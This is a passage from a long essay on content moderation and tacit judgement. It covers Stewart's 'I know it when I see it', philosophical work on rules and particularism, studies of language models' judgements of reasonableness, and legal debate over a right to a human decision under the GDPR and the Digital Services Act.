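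Some American judges have gone further than Fuller and claimed to recognise something they could not define. Ohio had convicted Nico Jacobellis of obscenity for showing *Les Amants*, a French film about an unhappily married woman, with a love scene near the end. In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but the majority could not agree on why, and no opinion attracted more than two votes. In a short opinion reproduced in *Regulation of Obscenity*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he thought the Constitution let states punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and doubted that he ever could, but he wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

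The legal scholar Oldfather counts Stewart among the judges who believe that law includes ideas that cannot be fully put into words, and that a judge may properly rely on a hunch to apply them. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes expressed a similar view in 1905, writing that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases".

Paul Gewirtz, a law professor at Yale, defended Stewart's remark, which many lawyers treat as a joke or a confession of failure, in *On "I Know It When I See It"* (1996). He argued that intuition and emotion play a larger part in judging than lawyers like to admit, and that they deserve more acceptance. On his account, Stewart was being candid about something that judges do anyway. Gewirtz thought that a judge needs both reasons and intuition, and that judges who deny having intuitions are still influenced by them.

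Stewart's candour did not help Jacobellis, who could not have consulted him before showing the film. His method was also impractical for more than a few cases. UMKC reprints a passage from *The Brethren*, Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's 1979 book about the Court, which describes how several justices and most of their clerks gathered every year to watch the films in pending obscenity cases. Clerks called out Stewart's phrase during the screenings, and Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose sight was failing, sat in the front row while someone told him what was happening on the screen.

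Stewart later abandoned the position. According to *Potter Stewart and "I Know It When I See It"*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he joined the dissent nine years after his opinion, when the Court adopted a new test in *Miller v. California*. The dissenters would have protected pornography for willing adults, largely because they found the existing tests too vague. According to MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Stewart also came to dread that the phrase would end up on his gravestone.

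But the majority's written test in *Miller* did not remove the need for recognition either. Under that test, a work is obscene if it shows sexual conduct specifically described by law in a "patently offensive" way, and if the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest and lacks serious value. Juries apply the values of their own community. The year before *Miller*, a Georgia jury had convicted a man for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood film, and the Georgia Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The US Supreme Court reversed it unanimously in 1974. Although the justices had their new test by then, they still had to see for themselves whether the film was patently offensive.

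### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can pick out a friend's face from thousands of others without being able to say how. Tacit judgement is the ability to tell cases apart in this way, using knowledge that one cannot fully put into words. Someone who grew up in Ecuador may hear at once whether "cholo" is affectionate or contemptuous, but be unable to list the cues they relied on.

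Polanyi's other famous example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is the cyclist. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and the resulting curve brings the rider upright again. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the necessary curve is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

An expert's inability to explain a judgement does not show that nobody could explain it. People often cite cyclists, who cannot state the rule they follow for keeping their balance, to show that some knowledge is beyond words, but a physicist can write that rule down.

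Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies who could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests were positive. The nurses could not explain how they did it, but researchers identified a range of signs by taking them through particular incidents in detail. Medical books did not mention some of these signs, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers used the results to create a training programme for new nurses. A platform could interview its best reviewers in the same way, and some of what they know about reclaimed slurs would probably be easy to write down.

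### Why a code might never be enough

The philosophical argument is for a stronger claim, that even a perfect interviewer could not turn good judgement into written rules.

The case begins with an example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way as before. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand that too. Any rule for interpreting the first rule will itself need interpreting, so no rule can settle by itself how it should be applied.

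Wittgenstein thought people follow most rules without interpreting them, because training and a shared practice have taught them what to do, so he did not conclude that any answer is as good as another. The moderators in India who removed pictures of people kissing had the words "sexually explicit" in front of them, but they lacked the drafters' practice of using those words. However, this argument applies as much to a speed limit as to a hate speech policy, so it does not show that contested posts are special. It also applies to both people and machines, since neither can reach a decision from the text alone.

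In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a written code can only approximate what a kind person understands. He pictures her as someone who reliably sees what kindness requires in each situation. If she tried to write a complete code of kindness, however carefully, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind.

McDowell uses Wittgenstein to argue that a kind person's decisions can be consistent, rather than a series of impulses, without a formula behind them. Even someone who adds 2 correctly has no formula that guarantees the next step, yet nobody doubts that adding 2 is a consistent activity, so it would be odd to require such a guarantee for kindness. This matters for the argument about noise because a reviewer who departs from the written rule may be following something consistent that the rule has missed.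 It does not show that any particular reviewer is doing so. McDowell describes a person who already has the virtue, whereas the federal judges in the sentencing experiment disagreed about identical cases, so at least some of them must have misjudged.

The third step is moral particularism, the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Its leading defender, Jonathan Dancy, bases it on the claim that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another (*Moral Reasons*, 1993; *Ethics Without Principles*, 2004). For example, borrowing a book from you normally gives me a reason to return it to you, but it may give me none if I find out that you stole the book from a library.

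Slurs provide a clear example. Suppose a post addresses a slur to a particular person. If the writer is a stranger, this counts in favour of removal, because it turns an offensive remark into an attack on someone. If the writer is a close friend and the two of them have used the word for years, addressing it to the friend is what makes it affectionate, so it counts against removal.

A drafter could reply that this only calls for a better rule, such as one forbidding slurs directed at strangers but allowing them between friends. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue more generally in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can describe how the same consideration counts for an act in one context and against it in another. Dancy therefore needs the further claim that the exceptions never run out. That claim is somewhat plausible here. A group of friends may use an affectionate insult to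 bully one of its members, who laughs along because he has no choice. A rule for that case would have to separate real laughter from forced laughter, and that rule would have exceptions too.

### Is there a pattern to learn?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave the main reply to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argue from how people learn moral words. A child who has heard adults call a limited number of acts cruel can apply the word to new acts, and other people mostly agree with her. If cruel acts had nothing in common except that people call them cruel, the examples would give her no guidance about the next case. They conclude that a pattern must connect the ordinary facts about an act with its being cruel, and so there is some general truth about cruelty, however complicated.

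Particularists answer that cruel acts do have something in common, but that only people who share a certain concern can see it. Described purely as movements and sounds, the acts might form a list with no pattern. The child can continue the list because she already minds pain and humiliation, as the adults do. She learns to notice cruelty rather than to identify the physical facts that go with it.

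This answer explains why a stranger might fail to learn the word. It does not fully answer the objection, because the child still gets all her information through her eyes and ears, so whatever she responds to must make some difference to what she sees and hears. Particularists can accept this and still say that the pattern a trained mind responds to need not resemble a principle that someone could write down and apply.

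Both sides, then, accept that people learn from a limited number of cases something that nobody has put into words. They disagree about whether to call it a principle, which matters a good deal in moral philosophy but little to a platform. Dancy suggested that neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, might help to explain how people learn morality without principles. Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), training small networks on cases of killing and letting die.

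### What machines can learn from examples

Even if nobody can write down good judgement, it does not follow that only people can have it, though critics of automation often argue this way. It would follow if machines could only carry out explicit instructions, a reasonable assumption for much of the twentieth century. But engineers never wrote down the rule for recognising a face. They trained programs on examples, and the programs now recognise faces very well.

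McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, relies partly on the older picture of algorithms as explicit rules. He argues that a public authority can use an algorithm without difficulty only where the law leaves little discretion and someone can break the decision into such rules. Vancouver's dog licences are an example, because anyone who supplies the required information and pays gets one. The city also has special rules for dogs with "a known propensity" to attack without provocation, and he thinks identifying them takes discretion and expertise. McCann describes an algorithm as containing "pre-programmed meaning" that excludes the alternatives. That fits a tax formula better than a language model, whose designers do not programme in the meaning of "provocation". His other point still applies to language models. Officials who apply a vague term to real people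 gradually work out what it should mean, and they are committed to the results in a way that a program is not.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether language models have absorbed unwritten human judgement. He chose judgements of reasonableness, a standard used in much of the law. A court may have to ask what precautions a reasonable person would take, or how a reasonable customer would understand a contract. Arbel says people find such judgements about as hard to explain as how they tie their shoelaces. He gave leading models of the time the scenarios from three published experiments on ordinary people and collected nearly 10,000 answers. Each answer came from a fresh session, so a model could not adjust it to match earlier ones. In some runs the model played a described person, such as a 61-year-old married woman with a high-school education.

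In the first experiment, someone fails to take a precaution and an accident follows. Law textbooks emphasise whether the precaution was worth its cost, but the human participants cared more about whether other people took it. Their ratings of negligence were about 5 points higher on a 21-point scale when they learned that 90% of people took the precaution rather than 10%. Whether the precaution was worth its cost changed the ratings by only about 1 point, which may have been due to chance. Models answering as people described to them also gave more weight to what others did, which changed their ratings by 9.7 points, compared with 4.4 points for whether the precaution was worth its cost.

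In the second experiment, a customer buys something only to earn reward points and does not care what it is. Participants thought that a lie about the points would matter more to him than a lie about what the product was, yet they also thought that he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Legal doctrine would suggest the reverse, but seven of the eight models showed the same odd combination. In the third experiment, all eight models agreed with ordinary people that a court would probably enforce a hidden fee, that the customer had consented to it less clearly, and that it was less fair still.

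Arbel concludes that the models learned from the way people talk about blame and consent, and did not just repeat the textbooks. This is good evidence that a machine can pick up judgements that people make but would struggle to explain. But the original studies, which appeared in 2020 and 2021, may have been in the models' training data, and Arbel does not claim to have ruled this out. Each pattern can also be stated in a sentence, as the last two paragraphs show. The experiments therefore concern knowledge like the cyclist's, which follows a rule that its users cannot state, and they do not show whether a model could follow a pattern that nobody could ever state.

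Other limits matter more for contested posts. The models were better at identifying which considerations matter than at judging how much they matter. A reviewer must either remove a post or leave it up, so a model that counts every relevant consideration in the right direction but gives one of them twice its proper weight will still get many close cases wrong. Arbel also finds that models lean towards majority views and reflect social norms only up to the date of their training data. Both problems make reclaimed slurs especially hard to judge, because a small community gives the word a new meaning while most text containing it uses the old one. He recommends that judges use models to check their intuitions but make the decision themselves.

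A model that handles the Arabic post well would also create a problem for defenders of uniform rules. If it succeeds because it has learned patterns in how people use slurs that the written policy does not state, then the policy does not fully explain its decision. Applying the same model to every user falls short of applying the same written rule to them. Keydar and colleagues meant this when they argued that language models bring discretion back.

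### When intuition deserves trust

If both people and machines can have unwritten skill, the question is who has actually acquired it. Kahneman and Gary Klein are well placed to answer. Kahneman, whose work on noise features in the case for uniformity, spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition. Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who usually think of one good plan and act on it without comparing alternatives. The two set out to map their disagreements and reported in 2009 that they mostly agreed.

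Kahneman and Klein both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A fire commander senses that a building is about to collapse because he recognises something he has seen before. Such intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that learning from experience requires immediate and accurate feedback. Chess players and nurses meet both conditions for much of their work. People who make long-range political forecasts do not, and Kahneman and Klein report that highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also cite a review of research across professions that found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, college admissions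 officers and court judges.

A mistaken intuition feels as certain as a skilled one, so people's confidence in their judgement is not evidence that it is right. This applies to Stewart's certainty that he knew pornography when he saw it.

Frontline moderators get plenty of practice, and for spam and other routine violations, the cues are probably reliable enough for them to develop real skill. But on contested posts, a moderator who wrongly treats a joke as hateful has no equivalent of the nurses' blood test to reveal the mistake. Removing the joke also keeps its audience from reacting to it, and those reactions would have been some of the best evidence of whether the decision was correct. A company can check decisions against an auditor's, but this mainly teaches moderators to predict the auditor. If the auditor misunderstands a dialect, moderators will learn the same misunderstanding, and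 they will appear more skilled as they agree with the auditor more often.

Expertise in one part of a job also may not extend to another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and bad at noticing fraud. In moderation, understanding what a post means is a separate skill from deciding what a platform should permit. People learn the first under very good conditions in their own communities, because anyone who misreads a friendly insult, or uses one on the wrong person, usually finds out within seconds. A gay man from Beirut may therefore have a well-founded intuition about whether the Arabic post was an insult, even if he has never moderated anything. Nobody gets comparable feedback on whether a platform should allow reclaimed slurs when some readers will still find them hurtful.

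The conditions that make a person's intuition trustworthy also make it possible, at least in principle, to train a machine to make the same judgements. Kahneman and Klein hold that reliable cues must be specifiable in principle, even when the expert cannot name them. A particularist who trusts experienced reviewers for this reason has to accept that contested posts contain such regularities, and that a model might learn them from enough good examples. For a small community's slang, those examples may not exist in any training data, and for now it is the community's own speakers who have them.

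## The case for a right to a human decision

Some legal scholars hold that certain decisions about people must come from another person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. They would object to leaving decisions on contested posts to a language model even if it judged them as well as the best human reviewers. Their claim is about what deciders owe to the people they judge, so greater accuracy alone cannot refute it.

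A right to a human decision has wide official support. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's supporters, whose jurisdictions cover most of the world's population. Much of this support takes the form of ethics guidelines. The right comes in several versions. In one, people can contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer. In another, they can opt out and ask for a human decision-maker. The most demanding version bars machines from some kinds of decision altogether. Under the first version, a platform could automate every initial decision about a post, as long as a person heard the appeals.

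### Why a correct decision might not be enough

Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, imagines a state that offers people on disability benefits an extra $20 a month if they let it monitor their social media accounts. If a program finds signs that they are fit for work, it stops their benefits, with no appeal. Pasquale thinks this would offend the claimants' dignity even if they could apply again, because a person should decide whether to take such a grave step. This objection rests on the idea that respecting people includes recognising what a decision will do to their lives, which a program does not do even when it reaches the right answer.

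People also want to be heard, and explaining yourself is only worthwhile if the listener might be persuaded. Pasquale argues that courts and agencies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can feel what prison or the loss of benefits would mean. He cites *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that whoever hears a case must also decide it. By that standard, an official who listened sympathetically but let a machine decide would not have given the person a hearing.

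A hearing can also prevent mistakes. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because of an incorrect automated background check. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But if preventing mistakes were the only reason for a hearing, a machine that could take in Taylor's information and correct itself would do just as well.

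Another argument is that somebody should have to answer for a decision. Pasquale cites a warning by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields". A machine feels no regret and does not mind losing money or freedom, so blaming it punishes nobody. This is a good reason to hold a person responsible, but it does not obviously require a person to decide each case, because a company's executives could answer for everything its software does.

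Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgement on grounds that would hold however much machines improve. They concede that the usual defence, that people catch errors machines miss, "will wear thin as technology evolves". They start instead from democratic equality, and argue that people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be the defendant, and the defendant could have been on the jury. The juror can therefore see the law as a limit that citizens have placed on themselves, and the defendant can see the trial as something citizens carry out together. A machine cannot take the defendant's place, so they argue that it should not serve as a juror until it can also be a defendant.

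Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that being able to trade places makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could treat defendants with sick children more leniently, but it would only be applying another rule.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, one reason to subject judges to the law is to stop them from becoming a class that imposes burdens it never bears. A machine has no privileges to protect, although its owners may. On a platform, this worry applies more to the executives who approve the policy than to the moderator or AI system that applies it.

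### Huq's objections

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the fullest case against the right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He looks mainly at decisions governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail. Because people design, train and test every automated system, he thinks the right can only mean that a person must step in after the machine has dealt with a particular case. He considers four kinds of justification for such a right and rejects them all.

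One possible ground for the right is accuracy. Courts already tolerate some errors, since proof beyond reasonable doubt does not rule out convicting the innocent, but they expect a process that keeps the overall risk acceptably low. Huq finds that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He takes seriously the problem of machine errors that fall mostly on a disadvantaged group, but returning decisions to people could leave the same unfairness in place and add more errors.

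A second kind of justification concerns the person whom the decision affects. Huq argues that the appeal to dignity can instead support automated decisions. People who apply for welfare may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a hurry and may dislike them. An impersonal machine could spare them that. He suspects that the demand for a human decider is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. He also doubts that a hope for mercy can support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy.

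Huq accepts that someone like Taylor may know a fact the machine lacks. But he insists on counting all the decisions reviewers would change, because reviewers will correct some errors and introduce others. When the federal sentencing guidelines became advisory, for example, differences between judges almost doubled in some places. Studies found that probation officers' risk assessments became less accurate when the officers overrode the formula.

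Limiting appeals to people the machine refused would not solve this, because some of those it rightly refused would appeal too. Huq calls them the Elizabeth Taylors. Reviewers cannot always tell them from the Catherines, who were wrongly refused, and people with money or education may be the most likely to appeal, however strong or weak their case is. If an Elizabeth wins, she may receive a benefit that someone else needed more.

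Huq also argues that a human reviewer has little to add when the law is a rule, such as a speed limit, because facts that the rule does not list cannot change the answer.

The third kind of justification is about how the decider reasons. Critics object that machines give no reasons, but many officials give none either, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Huq adds that designers build their reasons into a system before it decides any case. Critics also object that machines judge individuals by statistics about groups. To test this objection, Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour.

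Huq accepts that punishment deters only if it rests on evidence of what the person actually did. If officials punish people on the odds, regardless of what they did, nobody has a reason to behave better. He thinks this matters little for bail, which depends on a prediction. It matters more for posts, because removing a post means finding that its author broke a rule, and platforms hope to discourage others from breaking it. Software that removed a post because accounts like the author's usually break the rules would be relying on the odds. A language model that reads the post has evidence of what the author did, so the objection applies only to the first kind of automated moderation.

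The last group of arguments Huq considers concerns effects on society. Human deciders might slow down an overbearing state, check people's excessive trust in machines, or keep the law open to change. He sympathises with these aims but doubts that individuals can achieve them by invoking a right one at a time. He thinks audits or direct limits on concentrated power would work better.

### A right to a better machine

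Huq proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. Under this right, Taylor could complain that the system was badly built, but not merely that it got her case wrong.

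Companies that want a model to decide every contested post should be careful about citing Huq, because the introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision* says that machines should not make "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments", which include many disputes about hate speech. But Huq bases this limit on what machine learning could do in 2020, which was mostly to predict a measurable outcome from past data. Arbel's experiments on reasonableness suggest that machines have since become more capable of making moral judgements, at least those that most people share.

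A deeper difficulty is that contested posts, unlike bail decisions, have no later outcome against which to calibrate a model. The company would have to test its model against the policy or the people who wrote it. A perfectly calibrated model would then decide exactly as the drafters wanted, which would do little to reassure a user who thinks the drafters were wrong.

Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, supports Huq. In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he argues that machines should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, including those people's faults. He thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, especially where officials treat them carelessly or keep them waiting for years. His evidence includes eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently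 more likely to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. But people who are happy to let software settle a refund may still want a person to consider whether they have insulted a religion.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, also rejects the right in its current form, but he still wants people involved. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) examines the right's aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would have the law promote human agency "before, after, and above the loop", where the loop is the process that produces a single decision. On a platform, this could mean that users help to write the policy and can contest its results, and that outside auditors examine the whole system. *Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) argues that people inside the loop are so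 bad at recognising hard cases that they should commit in advance to following the machine.

### What defenders can answer

Pasquale would require four things in "all but the most trivial or routine cases": a chance to explain oneself, a human judgement, an explanation of that judgement, and an appeal. He has good reason to be wary of comparing people with well-built machines. Michigan used an automated system to accuse more than 40,000 people of receiving benefits they were not due, and billed them about five times the original amount. The charges turned out to be wrong in 93% of cases.

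Huq could fairly say that this system also violated the right he proposes, but that right is much harder to use. Someone who gets a false bill knows at once that it is false, but she cannot learn the system's error rate or inspect its training data. If she can take her own case to a person with the power to cancel the bill, she does not have to prove anything about the other 40,000. A series of such complaints may also alert the auditors.

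Defenders of this right can also answer the point about mercy by arguing that a defendant with no right to mercy may still have a right to a judge who is capable of it. Similarly, citizens may have a right to stand in an election even though nobody has a right to win one.

Huq's evidence about errors does not answer Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument, because they think role-reversibility has value even when it does not improve accuracy. Huq nearly concedes the same about a related view, that the state's moral authority depends on citizens taking part in its decisions. He does not find that view compelling, but he writes in a footnote that he is not sure he has a complete response, and he grants that his legal examples probably cannot refute it.

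The disagreement is therefore about how many extra mistakes to accept to have a human decide. In a murder trial, many people would accept some loss of accuracy to keep a human jury. But defenders of the right must also account for the harm that some of these mistakes do to other people. If human reviewers leave up more threats than an automated system would, the people threatened are worse off for the sake of the writer's dignity.

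### When the human is a frontline moderator

In these arguments, the decider is like a judge, who listens to the person concerned and can be lenient. But a frontline moderator often has less than half a minute for each post and never meets the author. The moderator is closer to Huq's powerful stranger who ranks people in a hurry, and it is hard to see how such a decision honours anyone's dignity.

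The argument from being heard is no stronger at the first review, which usually happens before the author knows about it. On appeal, the author's explanation can help only if the policy makes it relevant. Huq's point about rules is decisive when the rule is a list of words with no exceptions. But under Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs, an author's explanation that she belongs to the group the slur targets is relevant, and a language model could read it and restore the post. An author who wants to persuade somebody as well as get the right result needs a moderator who is free to act on being persuaded, a freedom that frontline moderators mostly lack.

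An anonymous contractor also cannot answer to users for a policy that somebody else wrote. A company can blame a careless moderator as easily as a software fault, so moderators can shield it from liability too. According to a 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, people placed in automated processes sometimes serve only as "warm bodies". The demand for accountability is strong, but the people to hold accountable are those who approve the policy and choose the system.

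Role-reversibility holds for moderators in a literal sense, because they have their own accounts and could lose a post under the same policy. But neither the moderator nor the author had a say in the policy, and the author will probably never get a turn at judging, so it would be a stretch to call the process self-government. A jury of users would come closer. Pasquale mentions a large Chinese platform that asks users to decide disputes between buyers and sellers in return for reputation points, though he warns that a company could eventually train a machine on their verdicts.

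A right to a human decision would therefore give users little if it only got them a frontline moderator. The arguments about being heard and about mercy both depend on a reviewer with time and some discretion, such as the specialists who handle the hard cases platforms escalate. No platform could provide such a reviewer for every post.

### Is a removed post serious enough?

Pasquale exempts trivial and routine cases, so whether his argument covers the removal of a post depends largely on how serious the removal is. Losing one post is less serious than losing one's liberty or income, but American courts have required hearings over fairly modest interests. In *Goss v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court held that public schools must let pupils tell their side of the story before suspending them for ten days or less. The Court required only a brief, informal exchange, which suggests that a smaller harm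 may call for a simpler hearing rather than none. The decision binds the state, not private companies, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is about democratic government, so it also needs some adjustment before it applies to a business.

The harm from a removal varies a good deal from post to post. Few people will suffer much from losing a joke they can rewrite in a minute. Removing a candidate's statement on the eve of an election can do damage that no later apology will repair, and a user suspended after repeated removals may lose customers or contact with friends. Members of a small group can also learn from a removal that the platform treats their own name for themselves as an insult. These differences favor a right that depends on the consequences of a decision over one that covers every removal.

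### What the law requires

European law already uses a threshold of this kind. *From digital rights to international human rights* (Shany, 2023) traces the idea to a 1978 French law, which the EU adapted in a 1995 directive and then in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision "produces legal effects" concerning them or "similarly significantly affects" them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

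Article 22 does not mention posts, so courts have to decide whether a restriction is significant enough for it to apply. In July 2024 a court in Amsterdam applied it to the platform X, whose software had restricted the visibility of an account belonging to Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher. The court took into account that he used the account for his work. A user who loses one holiday photograph would have a much weaker claim. Article 22 may still apply if a company adds a person who approves whatever the software recommends. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

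The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, deals with moderation directly and has no such threshold. Under Article 20, users can complain free of charge for at least six months after a platform removes or restricts their content. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The law therefore allows a model to make the first decision alone and requires human involvement only once somebody complains. Small companies are generally exempt from these complaint rules.

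Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the GDPR's Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, including data about political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Many contested posts reveal such information, so the stricter limits could matter for moderation if a removal counts as a significant decision.

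The EU may loosen its own rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that, according to the law firm Steptoe, would "significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decision-making". The draft would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also let them rely on the exception for contracts even when a person could have made the decision. This second change should worry anyone who shares Pasquale's fear that people will sign away their protections, since every user of a platform has accepted its terms.

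The EU's member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports, and the changes were still only planned in mid-November. Members of the European Parliament have proposed their own amendments, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of them for its *Ranking*. The Commission's proposal did not change Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, which requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints but does not require the platform to let them depart from its policy.

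## The case against making consistency the goal

A right to complain, such as the one in Article 20, lets users challenge one decision at a time. Supporters of uniform rules and defenders of human judgement also mostly ask how a platform should decide what to do with a single post. Other scholars think this is the wrong place to start. A large platform will make many mistakes whatever method it uses, so they ask how often it makes them, which users are harmed by them, and whether people have good reason to accept its authority.

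### Posts that do the same harm

In *A Hobgoblin Comes for Internet Regulation* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Rebecca Tushnet thinks consistency becomes a damaging goal once it means that all individual decisions must match each other. Several recent laws are based on the assumption that clearer rules and more appeals are the remedy when a platform treats similar users differently, since due process often includes treating like cases alike.

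It is often unclear which posts are alike. Tushnet asks whether calling the newspaper columnist Bret Stephens a "bedbug" is the same as calling a group of people bedbugs, and whether a breastfeeding photograph becomes nudity when someone posts it with sexual prose. She also cites James Grimmelmann's observation that an outsider may be unable to tell a post that condemns eating Tide Pods (laundry detergent capsules) from one that encourages it.

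She concludes that no rule can both specify in advance what it bans and treat equally harmful posts alike. A fixed list of banned words gives users notice, but people keep inventing insults, so the list soon misses some posts that hurt as much as those it bans. A company can extend the ban whenever it notices a new form of abuse, but then users cannot be sure beforehand what it will remove.

Defenders of uniform rules can accept this, because they promise the same result only for posts that share the features the policy names. Tushnet's argument shows that this promise may guarantee little, since a platform could keep it perfectly and still leave up a new insult that does as much harm as an old one it removes.

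Tushnet expects no more than "the roughest consistency" even from a platform that chose flexible rules, because posts are so numerous and varied. Users also deliberately write posts that nearly break a rule, because these attract more attention. She wrote this in 2024, before language models had taken over much of the review. One model may apply rules more uniformly than thousands of reviewers, which would weaken her point about volume, but people will still test its limits.

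### Who appeals

Like Huq, Tushnet expects some people to appeal more readily than others, and she argues that this is likely to worsen inequality between groups. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups. One group appeals 20% of its removals, the other appeals 5%, and half of all appeals succeed. The first group gets 100 posts back and the second gets 25, so the second group is left with more wrongful removals even though both started with the same number.

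This example is an argument against relying on appeals to produce equal treatment. It is a weak argument for abolishing them, because nobody in it is worse off than they would be without appeals. The danger is greater if the company also rewrites its policy to suit the people who complain most.

Tushnet adds that when a successful appeal changes the policy, the company may not revisit earlier removals. Language models could make this easier to fix, because the company can rerun the model under the corrected policy on posts it removed under the old one, including those whose authors never complained.

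### Grades and trademarks

Tushnet points out that other large institutions accept inconsistency. Teachers in state schools grade millions of students, and nobody expects every teacher in the country to give an essay the same grade and comments. Sensible school systems accredit and evaluate teachers rather than require identical grades. Two good teachers may disagree about what makes a good paper without violating any student's rights. The most important criticisms of such systems concern unequal effects by race, gender or disability.

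A removed post resembles a low grade in that both usually do limited harm and may reflect a reasonable difference of opinion. But a student with a low grade can still show the essay to anyone, while a removal takes the post away from its audience. Grades from many teachers also tend to even out over the years, whereas repeated removals can add up to a suspension. And a removal is a judgment that the author broke a rule, which makes it closer to a finding that a student cheated than to a judgment that the work was weak. When grades have serious consequences, as in national examinations, school systems often do try to make examiners mark alike.

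Her other example, the US trademark office, is closer to moderation because its examiners apply a written manual and accept or refuse each application. Hundreds of examiners handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year. The office judges each application on its own merits, and an applicant cannot win by pointing to a similar one the office accepted. For instance, the office approved some trademarks containing "MILF" and rejected others.

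But a trademark examiner gives reasons, and the applicant can answer them before the decision becomes final. A business that fails to register a name can often keep using it. The office can reasonably refuse to compare cases because it examines each one properly. Frontline moderators review posts hurriedly and without similar safeguards, so platforms cannot use the same justification unless they also review contested posts more carefully.

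### Choosing between kinds of error

In March 2020, Facebook announced a ban on advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. A month later, its automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while scammers' advertisements still got through. Douek (2021) uses the episode in *Governing Online Speech* to argue that whoever writes such a ban must also decide which mistakes to risk.

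Douek uses the term "posts-as-trumps" for an older approach that focuses on the speech interest in each post and sorts posts into permitted and forbidden categories. She argues that two principles, proportionality and probability, have largely replaced it. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests, such as safety and privacy, and requiring stronger reasons for greater restrictions. Probability means accepting that a platform will enforce any rule imperfectly, and deciding in advance what error rates are reasonable and which errors are preferable.

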